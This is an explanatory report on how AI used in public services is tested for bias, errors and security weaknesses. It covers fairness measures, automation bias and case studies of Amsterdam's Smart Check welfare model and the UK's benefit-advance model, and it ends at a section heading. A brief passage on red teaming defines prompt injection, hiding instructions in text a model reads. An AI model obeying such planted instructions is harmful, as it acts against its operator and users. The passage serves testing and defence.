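# Testing AI used in public services for bias, errors and security weaknesses

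## What is tested, by whom and against what

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out benefit claims for checking, search police photographs for a face, summarise case files and answer questions from the public. A mistake can cause someone to lose money, liberty or care, and that person usually cannot switch to another provider. Testing examines how often a system goes wrong, whether it goes wrong more often for some people than for others, and whether someone could deliberately make it fail. The operator is the public body that runs the system, and the developer is the company or team that built it. Sometimes one body is both.

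### The kinds of system

The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, wrote its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies. The guide lists eight types of AI in government, from fraud detection to tools that write computer code. Three broad groups matter most for testing because they produce different kinds of output: a score, a list of faces, or a piece of text.

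A scoring model turns recorded facts about a person or a claim, such as declared income or earlier overpayments, into a number. Its developer applies a statistical procedure to past cases with known outcomes to find which combinations of facts were associated with, for example, an overpayment. The score for a new case is an estimate, and someone has to examine the case to establish what happened.

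Face search software converts each image of a face into a list of numbers, designed so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. It compares a new image, such as a still from a shop camera, with a database of stored ones and returns the closest candidates. Some stored face will always be the closest, so the software will return a candidate even when the person is not in the database, unless that face scores below a set minimum.

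Language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The same model can summarise a social worker's meeting or hold a conversation with a citizen. If a developer connects it to other software, it can also look up a record, fill in a form or send a message, and a model that does this is called an agent. Language models are hard to test because free text seldom has one right answer to check it against, and repeating a request can change the wording of the answer and sometimes the facts in it.

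Many operators do not build the AI they use. The National Audit Office points out that the standard office packages from Microsoft and Google now include AI by default, that other software runs it in the background, sometimes without users noticing, and that cloud companies rent out ready-made models. Some operators take a middle course between building and buying, retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a trusted set of documents and gives them to the model with the question. An operator that buys its AI in one of these ways may know little about what the developer tested.

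### Three kinds of test

A bias test measures whether a system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people. The groups usually follow protected characteristics, the traits such as age, sex or race on which the law forbids discrimination. Testers need to know which group each person belongs to, what the system did with them and, when testing for errors, what the right answer was. *Validation and verification* (2025), guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, describes the basic procedure of splitting the test data by group, running the model on each part and looking for disproportionate results. A group can be at risk without being a minority of the population if the training data includes few examples of it. A model trained on domestic abuse records, for instance, might work badly on female perpetrators or male victims. For systems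 that write text, testers can use a paired test, which changes one detail of an input, such as a person's gender, and compares the two outputs. Testers still have to interpret any difference between groups, and mathematical measures of fairness can contradict one another.

A failure mode is a kind of error that a system makes repeatedly and recognisably, such as inventing a fact or leaving one out. To find failure modes, a tester needs a standard of correctness, and how hard that is to get depends on the task. For face search it is easy, provided the tester knows who is in each photograph. For questions about benefit rules it takes experts. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) built a set of 770 multiple-choice questions about food assistance in California. They based the topics on errors that official reviewers had found in real cases, and had two specialists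 independently confirm each answer. Summaries are harder still to test, because two good summaries of the same meeting can differ. The College of Policing suggests giving the same interview transcript to the tool and to a person who does the job now, then showing the results in random order to an expert who says which is better. It also advises running the tool several times on the same text, since one good output is little evidence that the next will be good.

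A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system act against the interests of its operator or users. Ordinary test cases rarely expose vulnerabilities, because attackers choose their inputs specifically to exploit them. Testers therefore use red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers and deliberately try to make the system fail. For example, they might try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model reads so that the model follows them as if its user had given them.

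The results of a vulnerability test also have to be read differently. One error in a thousand may be tolerable if errors are random, but an attacker who finds an input that works can use it every time. A red team that finds no weaknesses has shown only that those people did not find any with the time and access they had. Official rules do not always require red teaming, perhaps because it takes scarce skills. Under *Statement 28* of the Australian Government's standard for AI in government, agencies must test how a system handles incorrect or harmful inputs, but the statement says only that they "should" carry out red teaming.

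### Four outcomes and a threshold

Scoring models and face search both produce yes-or-no results, such as whether to flag a claim or return a face. Each result can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. A true positive is a case the system correctly flags, and a false positive is one it wrongly flags. A false negative is a case it should have flagged but didn't, and a true negative is one it correctly left alone.

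An invented benefits office has 1,000 claims, of which 50 contain an overpayment. The base rate, the share of a group that really has the property the system is meant to detect, is therefore 5%. A model gives each claim a score from 0 to 100, and the office flags every claim that scores above a chosen threshold. The results at two thresholds are shown below.

| Threshold | Claims flagged | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
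|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 920 |
| 60 | 180 | 45 | 135 | 5 | 815 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 catches 15 more overpayments but also flags another 105 people whose claims were correct. Recall (the share of real overpayments that the model catches) rises from 60% to 90%, while precision (the share of flags that are right) falls from 50% to 25%. Both rows show the same model at different thresholds. Unless a model separates overpayments from correct claims perfectly, changing the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

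Which row is better depends on the consequences of each type of error, so it can't be calculated from the scores alone. In the College of Policing's two extreme examples, a force should tolerate very few false negatives if they leave someone at risk of death or serious harm, but it can tolerate more false positives if each one means that an extra postcode receives leaflets about burglary.

The guidance also tells forces not to judge such tools by accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct. In the invented office, for example, the model classifies 950 of 1,000 claims correctly at a threshold of 80, an accuracy of 95%. A model that flagged nobody would have the same accuracy.

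The table's totals can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 claimants are migrants, that the base rate is 5% in both groups, and that 15 of the 30 false positives at the higher threshold are migrants' claims. Then the office has wrongly flagged 15 of the 190 migrants with correct claims, nearly 8%, compared with 15 of the 760 other claimants with correct claims, about 2%. If staff investigate only the claims that the model flags, the office's ordinary records won't show the false negatives for any group. To count those, somebody has to check a sample of the claims the model passed.

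### Why a good model can do badly in a service

The UK government's Central Digital and Data Office warns in *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) that AI systems can work well in a lab and fail in real conditions. It therefore separates evaluation of the model from testing of the whole system around it, including the interfaces and the flow of data. Operators who rely only on the test scores that developers publish for their models may miss such failures.

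A model's precision can change when it is used on a different population. Suppose the invented office lent its model to a district where only 10 claims in 1,000 contain an overpayment, and the model caught the same share of overpayments and wrongly flagged the same share of correct claims. It would flag about 37 claims in every 1,000, of which about 6 would contain an overpayment. Precision would fall from one in two to roughly one in six without any change in the software. The error rates themselves may also differ in a new population. The College of Policing therefore requires forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much it has already been tested. When real records are not available, testers use synthetic data, which are records made up to resemble real ones. The Australian Government's *Statement 26* asks agencies to understand the limits of such data and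 to document how closely the test environment matches the real world.

Prompts for language models also differ, because operators add their own standing instructions and users leave out details. The connected data differ too, so a model that accurately reads an outdated policy page will give an outdated answer. The people who read the output differ in training, workload and prior knowledge.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a model alone can overstate how well it helps the public. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. When given the full description directly, the models named at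 least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, who often left symptoms out, the models mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases. The participants' final answers contained one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group's result. Neither exam-style questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the shortfall. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing symptoms, but a test that gives the model the full description could not show whether they are.

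The choice of comparison matters just as much. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department on a tool that drafts follow-up questions for officials deciding unemployment claims. The tool did substantially better than the historical record, and the officials liked it. But in a randomised trial on real past cases, officials who used it worked no better or faster than colleagues who didn't. Presumably the unaided officials had also beaten the historical record, perhaps because people take more care in a trial. An evaluation based only on the historical comparison or the satisfaction survey would have led readers to credit the AI with the whole improvement.

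Test results also go out of date. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) notes that new data, model updates and shifts in use can introduce risks not foreseen in an earlier assessment, and it advises teams to keep reassessing. An operator that rents its model from a cloud company may not control when the model is updated.

### Who tests, and what they can see

What a tester can find depends on their access to the system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three forms. With black-box access a tester can only enter inputs and observe the outputs. With white-box access a tester can also inspect the model's inner workings, including its weights (the numbers set by training), which allows stronger attacks and closer study of how the model produced an output. Outside-the-box access covers training data,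 code, documentation and the findings of internal tests. They conclude that an audit with black-box access alone leaves a good deal unexamined, and that readers can't interpret an audit's result without knowing what access the auditor had.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. A tester can submit the same case repeatedly with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a human recruiter. Repeated queries can show that a system treats two groups differently, but often not why.

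Developers have all three forms of access, but they have an interest in a good result and usually lack the operator's real cases. The operator has the cases, outcomes and complaints, and can watch its own staff at work, but it may never see inside the product. The College of Policing expects a police force's own analysts to be able to run a bias test, but warns that a force that finds bias in an off-the-shelf tool may have few ways to correct it without access to the code. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the bodies that deploy their systems, although those bodies often have less power and fewer resources and are not best placed to spot the risks.

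An operator can hire a laboratory, a university or a security firm to do the testing, and the contract determines what the tester can see. Public auditors and inspectorates can often require the operator to provide documents and explanations, which amounts to outside-the-box access. However, they more often examine records than run a model themselves.

Journalists and campaigners have the least formal access, and what they can test depends on the kind of system. Anyone can put many questions to a public chatbot and publish the answers, but outsiders cannot query a fraud-scoring model directly. For that, they depend on freedom of information requests, leaks or the operator's cooperation.

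### The person who checks the output

Operators commonly respond to concerns about errors by pointing to human review, the rule that a person must check the system's output before anyone makes a decision. This safeguard works only if the reviewer notices the errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that less likely. A reviewer may act on a wrong suggestion or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

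*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was a simulation with a high error rate, so these figures do not carry over directly to a real clinic, but they show that expertise only partly protects readers from being misled by wrong suggestions.

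Other experiments find much weaker effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and military cadets in 3.9%. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The effect was weak or absent when experts did a task from their own work, and several of the studies that found it used paid online participants with no stake in the answer. Effort also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work, so staff with a backlog may leave more errors uncorrected.

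People also err in the other direction and ignore good advice. Gosciak and colleagues showed both errors in one trial with 125 caseworkers who help people claim benefits at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Caseworkers without help answered 49% of the questions correctly. Others received suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers could set. When the chatbot was right 96% to 100% of the time, these caseworkers scored about 76%, a large gain but still some 20 points below what they would have scored by copying every answer. On the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Measuring either effect required testing caseworkers with the chatbot, rather than the chatbot alone.

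Human review does not reliably filter out bias either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some participants saw recommendations from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and others from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and the discriminatory one biased their choices against women and Italians. They did not follow either model closely, which the researchers describe as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. People overrode the fair model in favour of applicants they preferred anyway. In *Bias in the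 Loop*, a study of fraud work in US federal agencies, Ugale (2026) similarly separates flaws in the model from the habits of the examiners who read its scores, such as looking for the frauds they already know.

The combined process therefore needs its own test. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sets out ways to do this in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Reviewers need the authority to override the system, realistic time for each case and training on the system's known failures. The institution should record every override and have staff decide some cases without the system's help. It should also occasionally plant false outputs, where this harms nobody, and measure how many the reviewers catch. This helps it interpret the number of overrides. If staff overrule the system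 in one case out of a hundred, the system may be very good, or the staff may have stopped checking its outputs.

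## Amsterdam's welfare screening model

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. The city both developed and operated the model. It tested Smart Check on past applications, corrected a bias against migrants, tried the corrected version on live applications in 2023, found new problems and stopped. It also let journalists examine the model and its results, so outsiders can follow the calculations in a real bias test.

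Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles in the childcare benefits system, and nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were found to have been falsely accused of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed to keep vulnerable people from running up debts by receiving money they would later have to repay, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

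### What Smart Check was meant to replace

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. Investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced, and the investigation may delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, supplied for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check, the city's screening model, was meant to take over the caseworker's initial check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those investigated, and show less bias than its caseworkers.

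The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, describes three human steps after a flag: one employee checks whether the application needs investigation, a second investigates, and a third makes the decision.

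The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that could stand in for them. The city knew that leaving out a protected characteristic does not guarantee equal treatment. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's manual for people who build its models, describes a school admissions model that kept rejecting foreign applicants after an administrator removed nationality, because postcode carried much of the same information.

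### Learning from past investigations

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 earlier investigations of welfare recipients. Staff had already found these people suspicious, so they did not resemble ordinary applicants. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

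That mismatch can change what a score means. Suppose a model learns to estimate probabilities from data in which half the cases deserve investigation, then scores a population in which only 7% do. If the two populations differ in no other way, the odds implied by each score should be about 13 times smaller. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to a probability of roughly 9%. The city's actual figures may have differed, but the example shows how a threshold that is reasonable in training can be far too low once the model is in use.

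The labels were also unreliable. The city admitted that deciding whether a case was worth investigating involved subjective judgement. If caseworkers had been quicker to see a problem in a migrant's file, the model would have learned that migrants' files contain more problems. A bias test can't detect this if it treats the same kind of label as the right answer, because it then counts the caseworkers' mistakes as correct.

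### Four measures of unequal treatment

The city first tested the model under realistic conditions by running it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Next, the city had to decide what to compare between groups. Lighthouse Reports applies four measures to the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

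| Measure | What it divides | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flags by everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags by all flags in the group | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags by everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags by everyone in the group who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

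A model has statistical parity if it flags the same share of each group. The false discovery rate is 100% minus precision, so equality on it means that a flag is equally trustworthy whichever group the person belongs to. The last two measures have the same numerator and similar names, but they answer different questions. The false positive share is the chance that the model wrongly flags someone picked at random from the whole group, while the false positive rate is the chance that it flags someone whose application was fine. (Readers of the handbook should beware that it uses "Positive Predictive Value", normally another name for precision, for the share flagged.)

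The first model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, meaning that a larger share of their flags were wrong. Both defenders and critics of the model could therefore have supported their case with an accurate figure.

The same figures can be used to calculate the base rate, the share of each group that needed investigation. Among Dutch applicants, wrong flags were 13.70% of the whole group and 25.86% of those who needed no investigation. Those who needed none were therefore 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or about 53%, of the group, which leaves a base rate of about 47%. The same calculation gives about 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Both rates are close to that of the training data and far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged in practice, so they are not estimates of how many of Amsterdam's applicants do something wrong.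 They also depend on the subjective labels, and past suspicion may account for part of the gap between the two groups.

With the base rates it is possible to fill in all four outcomes for an imagined 1,000 applicants from each group.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly passed | 261 | 243 |
| Correctly passed | 393 | 226 |

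### What the impossibility results rule out

Two mathematical results show why a model usually cannot be equal on all four measures. Both came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the tool was far more likely to wrongly label black defendants as high risk than white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, and the figures were correct on both sides.

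Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this was no coincidence. If a tool has the same precision in two groups at some threshold, and the base rates of the groups differ, then the tool cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates at that threshold. Her proof rests on an identity that holds within any group:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

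Recall is 100% minus the false negative rate. If precision and recall are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the right-hand side differs between the groups, so the false positive rates must differ too. The only exception is a precision of 100%, which makes the false positive rate zero in both groups.

Amsterdam's first model had a recall of about 44% for Dutch applicants (209 out of 470) and 59% for non-Dutch applicants (354 out of 597). The identity's three factors are about 0.888, 0.656 and 0.444 for the Dutch group, which multiply to 25.8%, and 1.482, 0.500 and 0.592 for the non-Dutch group, which multiply to 43.9%. Both products match the published false positive rates up to rounding. This shows only that the published figures are consistent with one another, since the identity is true of any set of counts.

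The second result concerns scores rather than flags. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means that 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3, for example, should have the property being predicted. The second is that people who have the property should receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same should hold for people who lack it. They proved that a method can meet all three only if it can predict perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. They also proved that a method that comes close to meeting all three must be close to one of those two cases. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement, so going back to caseworkers does not avoid this trade-off.

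Neither theorem covers the false positive share, the measure Amsterdam chose, but simple division shows how it relates to the false positive rate. The false positive rate is the false positive share divided by the share of the group that needed no investigation. If two groups have the same nonzero false positive share but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The other three measures in the table can all be equal across groups at once, because groups with equal shares flagged and equal false discovery rates also have equal false positive shares.

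The theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but a model can still improve on all of them together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. If a better model made half as many errors of each kind in both groups, the gap in the share flagged would shrink from 18.5 percentage points to 15.6, the gap in false discovery rates from 6.3 to 1.1, the gap in false positive shares from 4.0 to 2.0 and the gap in false positive rates from 18.0 to 9.0. Trade-offs are more likely when developers shift errors from one group to another without making the model more accurate, and Amsterdam's correction was closer to that. An operator who believes that every improvement must make another measure worse may give up too early on better data.

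### The city's choice

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly across groups. Its handbook separates assistive models, which help the people they select, from punitive ones, which burden them. Testers should compare false negatives for a subsidy model, because it does harm when it overlooks someone who needs the money. They should compare false positives for a fraud model, which does harm when it picks out an innocent person. The city rejected the false discovery rate, which it saw as a measure of efficiency that showed too little about the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

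The false positive share is also easier to calculate in practice. An operator needs only the size of each group and the outcomes of the flagged cases, whereas the false positive rate depends on cases that nobody investigated as well.

This choice can still leave people with faultless applications in one group more likely to be flagged than those in the other. If the first model had wrongly flagged 13.70% of each group, the false positive rate would still have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch ones, given the base rates above. The rates would differ because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group had faultless applications, so the wrong flags would be spread over proportionally fewer people. A migrant with a correct application could fairly object that the model was still more likely to flag her than a Dutch applicant whose application was also correct.

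After choosing a measure, a tester still needs to know how large a gap is acceptable. The handbook mentions the American four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination. But it advises teams to set their own limit with the people concerned, because there is no widely accepted method for setting one.

### Finding a bias and correcting it

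The first model did badly on the chosen measure. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which operators rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

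The city reweighted its training data to correct the model. Training normally counts every past case equally. Reweighting makes some cases count more, so training puts more emphasis on classifying them correctly. The city gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the opposite combinations.

Suppose 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases are labelled as deserving investigation. Counting each of those 40 as 1.25 cases and each of those 60 as about 0.83 gives both groups a weighted count of 50. Adjusting the remaining cases in the same way keeps each group's total at 100. Nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so the model gains less from inputs that only stand in for nationality. Developers need each person's nationality to set the weights, but the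 finished model does not use it. The method does not change any labels, even wrong ones.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in the test data, and in the city's internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports later found that the gap in false discovery rates had grown substantially. The original model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting increased that difference.

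Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials of something similar in a letter. He argued that a model that treated migrants fairly on average might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The handbook describes this problem, which it calls intersectional bias. Each further split of the data leaves fewer people in each group, so testing every combination soon becomes impossible.

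### The live pilot

Amsterdam then piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications and investigated the people it flagged. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, but according to the city's own pages, it started in April.

The earlier bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Its main purpose was to send fewer people to investigators, but it sent more than before, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'.

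The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a different account. It says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and sources also disagree about the design of the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. In the Pulitzer Center's account, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. If the model did replace the caseworkers' screening, any claim that it did better or worse than they did relies on a comparison with earlier applications, and the applicants may have changed since then.

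### Chance, the threshold or the applicants

A pilot of 1,600 applications is small for measuring differences between groups. Suppose half came from men and half from women, and the model wrongly flagged 108 men and 132 women, a 22% gap. If the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. With twice as many wrong flags, 216 men and 264 women, that probability falls to about 1%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged, as well as on the size of the gap. Lighthouse Reports also examined eight ways of dividing applicants into groups. Eight independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance threshold would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time, although some of these eight overlap.

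A badly set threshold probably explains the extra investigations. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low, as one would expect when more than half the cases in the training data deserved investigation. It finds the reversed bias harder to explain and does not attribute it to the threshold, but a low threshold can reverse a gap by itself on the measure the city chose. If a model flagged everybody, its false positive share in each group would be the share of people who needed no investigation, which was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants on the first model's figures. At a threshold of 0.56, the same model wrongly flagged more of the non-Dutch group, so the order must switch at some lower threshold. Reweighting had already brought the groups almost level, which would have made a switch easier. However, the 7% figure suggests that most live applications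 in both groups were in order. If so, the shares needing no investigation would be nearly the same, and the low threshold could account for only a small part of the reversal.

The applicants' circumstances may also have changed. The model learned from old investigations, and the city adjusted it on applications from 2021 and 2022, while the pilot used applications from mid-2023. The city could check this by running the original, unweighted model on the pilot's applications. If that model also wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants, reweighting could not be the main cause. But the original model would flag some applications that the corrected one passed, and the city may not know what an investigation of those would have found.

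Part of the pattern may also have come from the investigators. The pilot was biased against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers were, and in both cases city staff decided which flags were wrong. If staff were more reluctant to find fault with some applicants, the model's flags for those people would more often count as mistakes.

### What the public register still says

Smart Check's entry in the public register includes little of this. The city marked the model "Out of use", with an end date of September 2023, and last changed the entry in September 2025. Yet the entry still describes the pilot's evaluation as something the city will do after the pilot ends. It also still lists as advantages that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than a member of staff at identifying which applications need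 investigation.

Tests before the pilot supported those statements. By the time the city last edited the entry, however, it had judged the bias analysis inconclusive in its own evaluation, and the official in charge had ended the project over bias. A council considering a similar model would read in the register that Amsterdam's was fair and effective, and would have to look elsewhere to learn why the city no longer uses it.

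### Testing through the operator

Much of what is known about the pilot comes from the access the city gave Lighthouse Reports. The journalists asked for Smart Check's code and documents in early 2023. They expected a long dispute, because similar requests elsewhere had taken over a year, but the city handed everything over at once. They could enter an imaginary applicant into the model and see the score. But to measure errors they needed records of what had happened to real applicants, which European data protection law barred the city from sharing.

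The journalists and the city agreed on a workaround, which Lighthouse Reports describes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* as, to its knowledge, the first of its kind. The journalists wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city sent back only the total numbers of true and false positives and negatives for each group. These totals covered the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, and the model before and after reweighting. The journalists used them to confirm the city's main findings and discovered the bias against parents, which the city had not looked for.

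The method has limits. The city could have changed the numbers, although the journalists saw no sign of that and the results largely matched internal reports. The city also could not fully reproduce its own work. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. Totals for one characteristic at a time don't show how the model treated combined groups, such as migrant women. The journalists would have had to request that combination specifically, and each new request meant more work for city staff.

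Even so, the arrangement let outsiders test errors on real cases without seeing anyone's file. Amsterdam's model attracted unflattering headlines partly because the city had measured it. Other operators had much less to share. Rotterdam, whose fraud model Lighthouse Reports had investigated earlier, told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

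### Whether the tests succeeded

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

On one view, this is how testing should work. The city defined what it wanted, checked whether the model achieved it, and withdrew the model after one short pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. This standard is demanding because it requires proof that the model does not discriminate, but it seems reasonable for a system that can send investigators to someone's home. De Koning and others wanted to continue testing for perhaps another 12 months, but that might not have been long enough. If the model wrongly flagged about 15% of applicants,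 showing that the rates for two equally sized groups were within 1.5 percentage points of each other would take roughly 8,700 applications. At the pilot's pace, the city would have received about 4,000 to 6,400 in a year.

People who worked on such systems also object that the city held the model to a standard it has never applied to its staff. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the decision "a bit like no decision", because it restored a process the city's own test had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

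Critics of the project think the city should never have begun it. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the developers to drop age and several other inputs, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. De Zwart thinks it wrong to judge people by statistics about past behaviour, even if the errors are evenly distributed, and no bias test can answer that objection. He asked why the city did not build a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. That would be an assistive model in the handbook's terms, and its mistakes would mostly leave people's situations unchanged.

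The critics are right that the city decided too late, and with too little debate, whether to screen people this way. Its elected council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. But their argument also applies to suspicion by caseworkers, as van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, accepted when she said the existing system had always been discriminatory. Bodaar has ruled out using AI to assess applicants again.

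The city did plan to examine whether bias plays a role in its human process. In the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the council from 2024, Groot Wassink described a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would also provide a sample of cases that had not been chosen for looking suspicious, which Smart Check's developers lacked.

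## The UK's model for screening benefit advances

Amsterdam withdrew its model after tests on live applications found unequal treatment. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also found wide gaps between groups in its model for screening requests for benefit advances, but kept using it. The department both developed and operates the model. It argues that the gaps give little cause for concern because the model finds fraud and a person makes every decision.

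### What the model does

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance of up to the full expected amount, which they later repay. The DWP used to check claimants' circumstances face to face before paying an advance. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official, reports that after the department began taking applications online, it received about 100,000 fraudulent claims for advances in 18 months, worth an estimated £100 million to £150 million.

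The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used the model since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's public register of algorithms, describes a classifier trained on the outcomes of past requests for advances. The model uses data from the claim to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. It refers requests it rates as high risk to a caseworker, who approves or declines them. A claimant whose request is declined can make another, and the underlying claim for Universal Credit continues.

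### Two ratios and a band

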